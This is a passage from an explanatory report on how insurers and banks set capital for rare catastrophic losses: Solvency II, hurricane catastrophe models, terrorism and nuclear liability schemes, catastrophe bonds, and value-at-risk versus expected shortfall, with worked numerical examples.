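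These figures are little evidence of whether the 99.5% calculation is accurate, because most of the cases happened before Solvency II took effect in 2016, and insurers now hold far more capital than it requires. The European Commission found that they had on average more than twice the SCR in every year from 2016 to 2019, and 243% of it after markets fell in early 2020. Only 17 insurers were below the requirement at the end of 2018. How safe this makes them depends on the tail of the loss distribution. An insurer with twice the required capital has about a one in 8 million chance of failing in a year if its losses are normally distributed, but about one in 800 if they follow the power law in the table.

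EIOPA's data also suggest that a capital formula misses some of the main causes of failure. The two most common causes were managers or staff without the necessary skills, and poor governance and controls. The SCR covers only risks that insurers can quantify, and the directive excludes losses from strategic decisions and damage to reputation. A badly run insurer can therefore meet the 99.5% standard, although capital can give it time to replace bad managers, and Solvency II separately requires it to assess its own risks.

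Insurer failures sometimes harm customers too. EIOPA found that policyholders lost something in 30% of the cases that reached resolution, the stage at which authorities take over or wind up a failed insurer. A third of failures needed money from the state or from an industry guarantee fund. A manager at the Lloyd's Market Association (2020) said that non-life insurers in the UK and EU that fail have enough resources to pay policyholders in full, but EIOPA's data also cover life insurers and go back further.

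### What changes in 2027

Revised Solvency II rules, due to apply from early 2027, keep the 99.5% standard but change several related calculations, including the interest rates that insurers use to value payments due decades from now. These rates can matter more than the choice of probability. A promise to pay €100 in 40 years is valued at about €31 at an interest rate of 3%, but only €25 at 3.5%. For an insurer with such liabilities valued at €92 million at 3%, the higher rate would add about €16 million to its capital without any change in what it has promised to pay.

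The revision also alters an adjustment meant to stop brief falls in bond prices from wiping out insurers' capital, and it gives supervisors more powers. In its *Response to EC Solvency II Better Regulation consultation* (2025), Insurance Europe complained that the draft detailed rules were still too conservative and would make insurers' capital figures more volatile. It asked for changes to many of the calculations, but not for a different probability of insolvency.

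## How do insurers price disasters with almost no loss history?

Before 1992, most American insurers judged hurricane risk from past claims and their own experience. This seemed to work because few large hurricanes had occurred in the previous two decades.

### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of central Miami on 24 August 1992. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) puts the insured loss at $15.5 billion, nearly four times the previous record for a hurricane. Nine insurers failed as a direct result, and a tenth failed because of the levy Florida imposed on the surviving insurers to pay the nine's claims. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives higher counts, citing official figures of at least 11 failures and an industry count of at least 16 over 1992 and 1993.

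Most of the ten insurers were tiny. Eight of the nine that failed directly had between $1.4 million and $4.4 million of surplus each. The average homeowner's claim was about $35,000, so about 65 claims beyond what premiums and reinsurance could cover would have ruined a typical one. Even the country's biggest home insurer, State Farm Fire and Casualty, lost $4 billion, and according to Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) it was insolvent until its parent company put in emergency capital.

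Six years earlier, Karen Clark, an analyst at the insurer Commercial Union, had pointed out in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986) that adjusting old losses for inflation isn't enough to estimate future ones. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 cost $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some researchers thought a repeat could cost more than $30 billion because there was much more property to destroy. Lecomte and Gahagan report that the value of insured coastal property in Florida also grew, from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993.

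Clark recalls in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that insurers also weren't tracking the locations and values of their customers' properties. They used premiums to guess how large a hurricane loss could be, but premiums had grown more slowly than the property at risk.

Clark founded the first catastrophe-modelling company, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. *In Nature's Casino* (Lewis, 2007) describes a talk she gave in 1987 at Lloyd's of London, where underwriters assumed that even the worst catastrophe would cost a few billion dollars. Her model gave losses of more than $30 billion for a single storm, but nobody asked a question.

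A few hours after Andrew's landfall, Clark faxed her clients an estimate of about $13 billion. She says in Bermuda:Re+ILS's *The mother of cat models* that not even the clients believed it. One Lloyd's underwriter dismissed the damage as "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base". Three weeks later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still gave a figure of $7.8 billion. Claims took months to reach $15.5 billion. Clark told Lewis that many people called to buy the model, though nobody called to congratulate her.

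Clark knew Andrew's path and strength when she made the estimate. Its accuracy was therefore good evidence for her figures on property values and wind damage, but not for her estimates of how often such storms occur. Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was not a freak event. Hurricane Hugo had been about as intense only three years before, and had cost less because it hit a less populated coast.

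### How a catastrophe model works

Clark said in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that the structure of catastrophe models has hardly changed since her 1986 paper, so the paper is still a good guide to it.

The program starts by simulating a year of hurricanes. Between 1900 and 1985, 113 hurricanes made landfall in the United States, about 1.3 a year. Clark fitted a probability distribution to the yearly counts, and the program draws the number of storms from it. For each storm, it draws a landfall point. Clark smoothed the historical record along the coast so that a stretch with no recorded hurricanes still has some chance of one. Lewis's example is Georgia, which hurricanes had missed while hitting South Carolina and Florida on either side. The program also draws each storm's central pressure, forward speed, direction, and distance from centre to strongest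 winds.

The program next estimates the wind speed in each postal district. It starts with the hurricane's strongest wind, which depends largely on the difference in air pressure between the storm's centre and its surroundings, because the square of the wind speed is proportional to that difference. It then reduces this speed according to the district's distance from the band of strongest winds and the hours since landfall.

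Damage functions from engineering studies then convert wind speed into damage as a percentage of each building's value, adjusted for its age and construction. Clark says that repairing a modern high-rise with only 5% damage might cost 20% of its replacement value.

Modern models then apply the terms of each policy, a step that Clark's 1986 version left out. Suppose a house insured for $400,000 suffers 15% damage, or $60,000. If the owner must pay the first 2% of the insured value, or $8,000, the insurer owes $52,000. The model adds up what the insurer owes on all its policies to get its loss from that storm.

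Clark simulated 2,000 years of losses for a hypothetical insurer with $7.2 billion of cover. The average loss was $9 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the loss exceeded $118 million. Only 20 of the simulated years had losses above the 1-in-100 level, and only two had losses above the 1-in-1,000 level, so estimates of the far tail need much longer simulations. Lewis reports that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a competitor of AIR, simulated a 100,000-year history of hurricanes.

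### From simulated storms to a price

Suppose that a model for one insurer contains only four kinds of storm.

| Storm | Average number a year | Loss, $ million | Number × loss, $ million | Chance of a loss this large or larger in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major hurricane, direct hit on a city | 0.002 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Major hurricane, near miss | 0.008 | 500 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Moderate hurricane | 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 4.9% |
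| Weak hurricane | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 22% |

The average annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, $14 million. The last column gives the exceedance curve, which shows how likely the insurer is to lose at least a given amount from a single storm. Each point is the sum of the rates of all storms that cost at least that amount. Losses of $100 million or more occur 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average, which means a 4.9% chance of at least one such loss in any one year.

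Insurers use the average annual loss to set premiums and the curve to decide how much capital and reinsurance they need. Under the EU's 99.5% standard, this insurer's requirement for hurricanes would be $500 million, because the chance of losing more than that is only 0.2%. The requirement would be the same if a direct hit cost $20 billion instead of $2 billion. But the average annual loss would rise from $14 million to $50 million, and the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years would rise from about $800 million to about $4.4 billion.

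The table also shows why recent claims are a poor guide. In 61% of decades, this insurer would see nothing worse than weak hurricanes, and its claims would average about $2 million a year, a seventh of the true long-run cost.

The loading that insurers add to the average loss has to be larger for rare events, because they set aside a lot of capital compared with the loss they expect. Lewis found that traders who sold insurance against extreme market crashes charged four to five times their expected loss. Prices for hurricane cover have been much less consistent. Clark warned in 1986 that insurers in risky areas tend to compete away the charge for catastrophes after a few quiet years. According to Lewis, the industry quintupled its prices right after Hurricane Andrew, then let them fall nearly all the way back within a few years, although the risk had barely changed.

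### What each new storm can test

Catastrophe models work fairly well for hurricane winds because modellers have much better data on the parts of the problem than on the total loss. Clark had 86 years of weather records. She told Boston University (2010) that insurers typically used five or ten years of claims. Meteorologists understand how a hurricane produces wind, and insurers can map the buildings in its path. Each storm also provides a lot of evidence about damage. Andrew led to about 280,000 homeowners' claims in Florida, and insurers then revised their damage functions to allow for builders who ignored the building code and for the jump in labour and material costs after a disaster.

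But those 280,000 claims came from one storm, so they add only one observation about how often such storms occur. Clark conceded in 1986 that there were no actual data to compare with her model's loss distribution. Modellers can check that simulated storms resemble real ones and that the damage functions match past claims, but they can't check a 1-in-200 loss directly. Frezal makes the same objection to solvency rules. It has less force here, because extrapolating from the physics of storms is safer than extending a curve through ten or so annual results. The main danger is that the modellers leave out something important, which will then be missing from every simulated year.

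### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck just east of New Orleans in August 2005. Within hours, the three main modelling firms sent out estimates of the insured loss. According to Lewis, AIR estimated $12.7 billion to $26.5 billion, RMS $10 billion to $25 billion, and Eqecat $9 billion to $16 billion. Insurers eventually lost more than $40 billion, well above all three ranges.

The main reason was that the city's levees broke, and about 80% of New Orleans flooded. In RMS's simulated 100,000-year history, no storm that struck so far from the city had caused the levees to fail. A longer simulation wouldn't have helped, since it would have used the same assumption about the levees. Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005) reports that AIR's model left out inland flooding because most insurers didn't cover it. But after the storm, it was unclear how much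 of the flood damage insurers would have to pay for, and some disputes were likely to end in court.

Bad data made things worse. In Insurance Post's *The final blow*, AIR's head of research says that replacement values were of questionable accuracy at about 90% of the companies his firm analysed. A Swiss Re executive told Insurance Journal that even in the previous year's hurricanes, many local insurers' losses had differed from their models' figures by a factor of two or three.

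Insurers had also relied too much on a single point of the exceedance curve, called the probable maximum loss. Clark argued in Carrier Management (2015) that this led them to miss concentrations of property in places that did not affect that figure. The insurer in the table, for example, could insure property in another state where a 1-in-1,000-year storm would cost it $3 billion, and its 1-in-200 loss would still be $500 million.

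### When the whole market uses the same models

Even when modellers assume a storm of the same track and strength, their loss estimates can differ widely. Lewis compared estimates of what the Miami hurricane of 1926 would cost if it struck again: $63 billion from Eqecat, $80 billion from AIR and $106 billion from RMS. The gap hasn't closed much since. For a repeat of Andrew today, Insurance Journal reports estimates of about $100 billion each from RMS and Verisk, which now owns AIR, but $70 billion from Karen Clark & Company. Estimates of a 1-in-200 loss are even less certain because they also depend on how often such storms occur.

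An insurer that sees several estimates at least knows the true figure is uncertain. If nearly every insurer uses the same model, an error in it will leave them all short of capital at once. A manager at the insurer Amlin told Leader's Edge (2015) that this had happened with American subprime mortgages, where default rates went far beyond the range of the models and "the whole market went at the same time."

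Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) tested the idea in *A simulation of the insurance industry* by simulating the balance sheets of many insurers facing heavy-tailed losses. When the insurers shared too few risk models, more of them defaulted and the industry earned less. Reinsurance reduced the problem but did not remove it. Heinrich and colleagues concluded that regulators should encourage insurers to use different models. This conflicts with the case for a common yardstick in the previous section, since insurers that all make the same errors are more likely to fail together.

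Insurers can also suddenly need more capital when a modelling firm revises its estimates. After Katrina, RMS convened a panel of scientists and increased its estimate of how often a storm of that size would occur from once in 40 years to once in 20. Credit rating agencies relied on such figures, and Lewis reports that insurers had to raise $82 billion from shareholders to keep their ratings.

Clark said in PropertyCasualty360's *Karen Clark Model Citizen* (2012) that she was "horrified" to find after Katrina that company boards didn't fully understand how uncertain the models were. She advises insurers to work from a range, such as $250 to $650 for the hurricane part of a home premium, instead of a single figure of $500. Her second company sells alternatives to the established models, so she has a commercial interest in criticising how insurers use them, but the spread of estimates for Miami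 supports her view that the models are uncertain.

### A changing climate

Clark's 1986 model assumed that the probability distributions for hurricanes stay the same over time. Climate change makes this assumption doubtful. Insurance Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) cites research from Swiss Re, which expects higher temperatures to make hurricanes more intense and rising seas to worsen coastal flooding.

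So far, growth in property has been easier to measure than any change in the storms. In simulations, the same storm as Andrew would now cost 4.5 to 6.5 times the original loss. Insurers can update property values every year, but a change in the frequency of rare storms may take decades to show up in the record. If a 1-in-100-year storm becomes a 1-in-50-year storm, the chance of not seeing one in the next 20 years falls only from 82% to 67%. Modellers therefore have to revise their storm rates mainly from climate science. The scientists on the RMS panel thought that warm seas were producing more and fiercer storms, but couldn't agree on whether global warming or a natural cycle was responsible.

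Recent storms have also caused damage that the models estimate poorly. Hurricane Helene in 2024 caused severe flooding and landslides far inland, including in Asheville, North Carolina. The insurance broker Jencap said traditional models had underestimated this danger because they focused on the coast. Tornadoes, hail and floods remain harder to model than hurricane winds.

### Attackers who adapt

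Terrorists choose their targets and can change their plans when security improves. Suppose an attacker picks whichever of two towers offers the greater expected damage. An attack on the north tower has a 50% chance of success and would do $1 billion of damage if it succeeded, so the expected damage is $500 million. An attack on the south tower has a 70% chance of success and would do $600 million, so the expected damage is $420 million and the attacker chooses the north tower.

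If new guards there cut the chance of success to 30%, the expected damage per attack on that tower falls to $300 million and the attacker switches to the south tower. Overall, expected damage per attack drops by 16%, compared with 40% in a model that treats the target as fixed. The south tower now bears all the risk, although its owner has changed nothing and it has no history of attacks.

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers barely considered how to price terrorism, and Trout notes that standard commercial policies usually covered it at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, then the largest insured loss ever. Many insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

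Terrorism models are structured much like hurricane models. Engineers can calculate what a truck bomb of a given size would do to the buildings around it, so modellers can simulate attacks on a long list of likely targets. Attack rates are much harder to estimate, and modellers rely on expert opinion or on game theory, as in the example of the two towers. Many insurers also limit the total cover they sell within a few hundred metres of a likely target, which they can do without estimating the probability of an attack. Trout reports that underwriters consider the models very uncertain but better than nothing.

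Cyber attackers adapt as well, and a single flaw in widely used software can cause losses in many countries on the same day, so insurers can't spread the risk by selling policies in different places. Modellers have to track which customers depend on the same software or cloud provider, much as a hurricane modeller tracks which houses stand on the same coast. They often use hand-made scenarios for the worst cases. Trout collected published estimates of a catastrophic cyber loss, including $23.8 billion of insured losses in the United States from selected scenarios and $30 billion for a 1-in-250-year event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar scenarios for AI agents.

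Trout thinks insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32% of premiums that year. This is weak evidence, because much of the NotPetya loss fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Insurers also can't learn much about the tail from a few profitable years, as Florida's hurricane insurers found in 1992. Trout adds that cyber insurers are profitable partly because they exclude catastrophic scenarios or set low limits on them, so their customers bear the largest losses.

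## Who pays when a loss is too large for private insurers?

Cyber insurers that exclude catastrophes are following an old rule that some risks don't suit insurance. Textbooks differ slightly on what makes a risk insurable. The table applies the usual criteria to one easy case and two hard ones.

| Criterion | House fires | Reactor accidents | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar risks that rarely strike together | Yes | No, the US has only 94 operating reactors | No, one attack can damage many insured buildings |
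| Insurers can estimate the chance and size of losses | Yes | Roughly | Poorly |
| Losses are accidental | Mostly | Yes | No, attackers choose their targets |
| Losses are easy to identify and value | Yes | No, cancers may appear decades later | Mostly |
| The insurer could pay the largest possible loss | Yes | No | No |
| Customers can afford the premium | Yes | Only for limited cover | Only for limited cover |

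Few risks meet every criterion. Insurers cover hurricanes, for example, although one storm can hit thousands of their customers. Extreme losses are often uninsurable because the capital needed to back the promise to pay is too expensive. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $10 billion. The expected loss is only $10 million a year, but an insurer needs $10 billion available in case the disaster happens. If shareholders want to earn 6% a year more than they would from safe investments, that capital costs $600 million a year. The premium has to cover both amounts, which makes it about 61 times the expected loss.

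Suppose instead that one company covers ten such risks in different parts of the world with the same $10 billion. If the risks are independent, the chance that two of them strike in one year is about 1 in 22,000. The capital cost per risk falls to $60 million and the premium to $70 million. No insurer can share capital this way for a risk that is one of a kind, or across ten risks that would all strike together.

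### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy, often from companies that spread risks around the world. The hurricane insurer in the previous section stood to lose $100 million in a moderate storm, $500 million in a near miss by a major storm and $2 billion in a direct hit. Suppose it bears the first $100 million of any loss itself, buys reinsurance for the next $200 million and uses a catastrophe bond for the $200 million after that.

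| Loss, $ million | Insurer's first share | Reinsurers | Bond investors | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1,500 |

To issue the bond, the insurer arranges for a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company whose only business is this contract. Investors such as pension funds deposit $200 million with the vehicle for three years, and it buys safe assets such as short-term government debt. If the assets yield 4%, they earn $8 million a year. The insurer adds a premium of $10 million a year, so the investors receive $18 million a year, or 9% of their deposit.

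If no large hurricane strikes in the three years, the investors get their $200 million back. If a near miss costs the insurer $500 million, the vehicle sells its assets and pays the insurer the full $200 million, so the investors lose their deposit. The bond covers losses above $300 million, so a $380 million loss would cost the investors $80 million. In the model, storms that wipe out the bond arrive once every 100 years on average, which gives the investors about a 3% chance of losing everything over the three years. Their expected loss is $2 million a year, a fifth of the premium.

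This is still a reasonable deal for the insurer. On the terms above, using $200 million of its own shareholders' money would cost $12 million a year, and the shareholders would also bear the hurricane losses. The investors' money is already in the vehicle, whereas a reinsurer might fail in the same catastrophe. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. A terrorism bond would lack much of that appeal, since a big attack can also bring down the stock market.

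Some catastrophe bonds pay according to the insurer's actual losses. Others use a parametric trigger, a physical measurement such as a storm's central pressure as it crosses a particular stretch of coast. A parametric bond can pay within weeks because nobody has to wait for claims. But it carries basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match the insurer's loss. For example, a weak, slow storm might cause $500 million of damage without meeting the pressure threshold, and the insurer would receive nothing.

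With this protection, the insurer's own 1-in-200 loss falls from $500 million to $100 million, so it could meet the EU standard for hurricanes with $100 million of capital. A direct hit would still leave it $1.5 billion short, the same shortfall it would have had with $500 million of capital and no protection.

### After an insurer fails

In the United States, some of that shortfall would pass to the state's guaranty association, which pays the claims of failed insurers. Most associations cap payment on a property claim, commonly at $300,000. They raise the money after the failure by charging the surviving insurers, usually no more than about 2% of premiums a year. In a state where insurers collect $10 billion of premiums a year, that is at most about $200 million, so raising $1.5 billion would take more than seven years. This works for the occasional failure of a small insurer, but after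 a bigger disaster the levy can ruin a surviving insurer, as it did in Florida after Hurricane Andrew.

Insurers can also share a risk before anything goes wrong. In a pool, each member takes a fixed fraction of every policy. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so they keep its profits and have a reason to watch each other's safety. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for frontier AI developers. The American nuclear industry uses both pools and mutuals, along with a legal limit on its liability.

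### Nuclear power

American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers wouldn't provide enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release. In return, the law caps the total. Money for victims of an accident at a large reactor comes from these sources, in order:

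| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance on the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments by all reactor owners, up to about $158 million per reactor | about $15 billion |
| A possible 5% surcharge on those payments | about $0.75 billion |
| **Cap on the industry's liability** | **about $16.3 billion** |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers, provides the first $500 million of coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million.

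Reactor owners fund the next layer themselves. They pay nothing until an accident at any of the 95 reactors in the scheme causes more than $500 million in damage, and then they split the excess equally per reactor. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If this layer ran out, Congress would decide whether to provide more. Victims couldn't claim on their own home insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

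Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance and don't contribute to the shared layer. The federal government pays any damages above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million. These rules could matter more in future, since some companies plan to build plants out of many small reactors.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The insurance pool gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. It paid about $71 million in total, roughly half of the cover then available from private insurers, so the shared layer has never had to pay.

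The accident also showed that an owner might be unable to afford its own clean-up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of clean-up insurance for each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that utilities set up after Three Mile Island, provides it.

The evidence that this insurance made reactors safer is suggestive at best. Trout reports that the pool's engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Their ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a mostly private safety index that the industry compiles, so the insurers seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. But a large reactor sells several hundred million dollars of electricity a year, so even doubling a $1.1 million premium would hardly affect its finances. The inspections and the threat of losing legally required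 cover probably matter more than the premium.

Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, compared with once in 20,000 in the leading government-commissioned study. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums include a charge for capital as well as the expected loss, which can make insurers look more pessimistic than they were. None of this evidence measures whether insurance reduced the number of accidents, which would be hard to establish because there have been so few and because a federal regulator was supervising the same plants.

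### Terrorism after 2001

Insurers paid for less than half of the roughly $80 billion of damage from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They then cut back terrorism cover so much that it was hard to find at almost any price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. Banks were reluctant to finance large buildings without terrorism cover.

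The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* says more than $15 billion of property deals stalled or collapsed over the next 14 months. It also cites a White House estimate of 300,000 lost jobs. The Roundtable lobbies for property owners and took the $15 billion figure from its own survey. The United States was in recession for part of 2001, so it is hard to say how many of those jobs were lost because of the lack of insurance.

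The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, makes the federal government a reinsurer of terrorism losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Extension Act (TRIA)* notes that these customers don't have to buy it. The government contributes only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.

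Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums loses $1.2 billion in a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million. Of the remaining $1 billion, the government pays $800 million and the insurer $200 million, so the insurer bears a third of the total. Neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything for the programme's losses above $100 billion in a year.

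Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After a smaller attack, the Treasury must recover its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies, but after a very large one it may choose not to.

The Act was supposed to last three years, but Congress has extended it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034, and the Senate unanimously passed its own version in September. According to the Real Estate Roundtable, the House bill would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, while the Senate bill would keep the existing structure. The House scheduled a vote on terrorism insurance for 8 December, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026).

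No attack has triggered the programme, as Hemenway reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the actuary Hermann asks whether a scheme designed for physical terrorism could handle a catastrophic cyberattack. The Treasury might struggle to certify such an attack if nobody knew who was responsible or what they wanted.

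### Are caps and backstops subsidies?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say that it spares the nuclear industry part of the cost of its worst accidents, and they are right that this weakens the incentive to prevent them. Suppose a company owns one reactor and $5 billion of other assets, and causes an accident that does $90 billion of damage, roughly the public's losses from the Fukushima disaster according to media reports. Without the Act, the company could lose all $5 billion. Under the Act, it owes about $166 million on top of its insurance, the same as every other owner of one reactor. It still loses the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but liability deters it much less. The victims, however, have $16.3 billion to share, over three times what the company could have paid.

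The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. In this example, about $74 billion of damage exceeds the cap. If such an accident has a 1-in-100,000 chance per reactor each year, the expected excess is $740,000 a year, less than the premium for the first $500 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected excess is $7.4 million a year, which would add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from a large reactor. A private insurer would charge far more than the expected excess because of the capital it would need.

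Defenders of both laws reply that without them there would be no cover, which was largely true of reactors in the 1950s and of terrorism in 2002. That is a reason for the government to provide cover, but not to provide it free. In the $10 billion example at the start of this section, a single insurer had to charge $610 million because it needed the capital in advance. A government can borrow after the disaster, so it could charge the expected loss of $10 million, or several times that, and still be much cheaper. An industry that couldn't afford even the expected loss would probably be doing more harm than good. Trout thinks a well-designed backstop could charge for risk in this way and raise safety standards, but warns that a badly designed one creates severe moral hazard.

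The Real Estate Roundtable says the terrorism programme has cost taxpayers almost nothing, but that is weak evidence because a guarantee costs little until someone uses it. The Roundtable also cites a 2024 Treasury report that found private reinsurers still couldn't replace the programme. Congress originally meant to give them three years to build that capacity. Terrorism may be uninsurable, but reinsurers have also had little reason to compete with a government that charges nothing in advance.

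## How do value-at-risk and expected shortfall set capital for trading losses?

Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to set capital for trading losses, on condition that the models pass a test comparing forecast losses with actual results. A bank's trading desk buys and sells shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), and it makes or loses money every trading day. The bank can therefore make this comparison about 250 times a year, while an insurer of nuclear plants may wait decades for a loss that tests its estimates.

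### From past prices to a capital requirement

A common way to calculate VaR is historical simulation. Suppose a bank owns $200 million of shares and $300 million of government bonds. It takes the price changes on each of the last 500 trading days and applies them to what it owns today. If shares fell 3% on one of those days and bonds rose 0.5%, today's holdings would lose $6 million on the shares and gain $1.5 million on the bonds, a net loss of $4.5 million. The bank repeats this for every day and ranks the 500 results. If the sixth-largest loss is $5 million, five of the 500 results, or 1%, were worse, so the one-day 99% VaR is $5 million.

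Other banks assume that returns follow a normal distribution and multiply their standard deviation by 2.33, or they simulate thousands of random price moves. Historical simulation needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can't produce a price move larger than any in the record, and the VaR will be low if the 500 days were calm.

The Basel Committee first proposed a standard formula for trading risk, but banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the compromise, which let banks use their models if they calculated a 99% VaR over ten trading days from at least a year of data. The capital requirement was the previous day's VaR or three times its average over the last 60 days, whichever was higher. Banks could estimate the ten-day VaR by multiplying the one-day figure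 by √10, which assumes that daily moves are independent. In the example, the ten-day VaR is about $15.8 million, and three times that is about $47 million.

Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied that market returns often have fatter tails than the models assumed, that volatility and correlations can change abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. The protection the multiplier provides depends on the tail of the return distribution. If returns are normal, a loss greater than three times the 99% VaR practically never happens. If they follow a power law with tail index 3, a typical estimate for share prices, such a loss is 27 times less likely than one that exceeds the VaR, and would occur about once a century.

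### Counting the exceptions

Backtesting compares a model's forecasts with actual results. In *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Committee told banks to do this by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the one-day VaR. The test uses one-day VaR because a trading desk changes its holdings too much over ten days for the comparison to be meaningful. A correct 99% model should have two or three exceptions in 250 days. More than four can raise the multiplier.

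| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that a correct model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

The Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty model back to roughly the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. With normal returns, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, but in the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic.

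The Committee admitted that the test isn't very powerful. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. The test also assumes that an exception today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely.

### Two bonds that seem to have no risk

A VaR model can pass every backtest and still give misleading results. Suppose a bond has a 0.4% chance of defaulting and losing 100, and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99.5% VaR is zero because the chance of a loss is below 0.5%. With two such bonds that default independently, the chance of at least one default is about 0.8%, so their combined VaR is 100, even though each bond's VaR is zero on its own.

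As in the hurricane example, VaR also doesn't measure how large the rarest losses are. If a default on one bond cost 10,000 instead of 100, the bond's VaR would still be zero.

Expected shortfall deals with both problems. For a single bond, the worst 0.5% of cases consist of the 0.4% in which it defaults and another 0.1% in which it loses nothing. The average loss across them is 0.4/0.5 × 100 = 80.

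| Position | 99.5% VaR | 99.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond, possible loss 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two such bonds | 100 | about 100 |
| One bond, possible loss 10,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

The two bonds together have an expected shortfall of about 100, less than the total of 160 when they are measured separately, so diversification now reduces measured risk. Using VaR to control individual traders can also miss risk to the whole bank. If a hundred desks each held one of the original bonds, every desk would report a VaR of zero, but the bank would have a one in three chance of at least one default and a VaR of 300.

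In the late 1990s, the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed four axioms for a sensible measure of risk. Boonen lists them in his comparison of the two measures. A measure that satisfies all four is coherent:

- **Monotonicity:** a position that loses at least as much as another in every case has at least as much risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss of 1 raises the risk by 1.
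- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Sub-additivity:** the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Expected shortfall is a coherent risk measure, which means in part that it is sub-additive: the measured risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. VaR can violate this property. The violation matters little when returns are close to normally distributed, and most when a portfolio is exposed to rare, large losses such as defaults. In 1996, the Basel Committee noted that banks had offered little evidence that their models captured default risk on bonds, and it kept a minimum capital charge for that risk.

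Some researchers doubt that all the axioms are desirable. Positive homogeneity, for instance, fits poorly when a position is so large that the bank can't sell it without moving the price. Expected shortfall is also infinite for the infinite-mean losses described earlier, so it can't be used to set capital against them.

### August 2007 and forced selling

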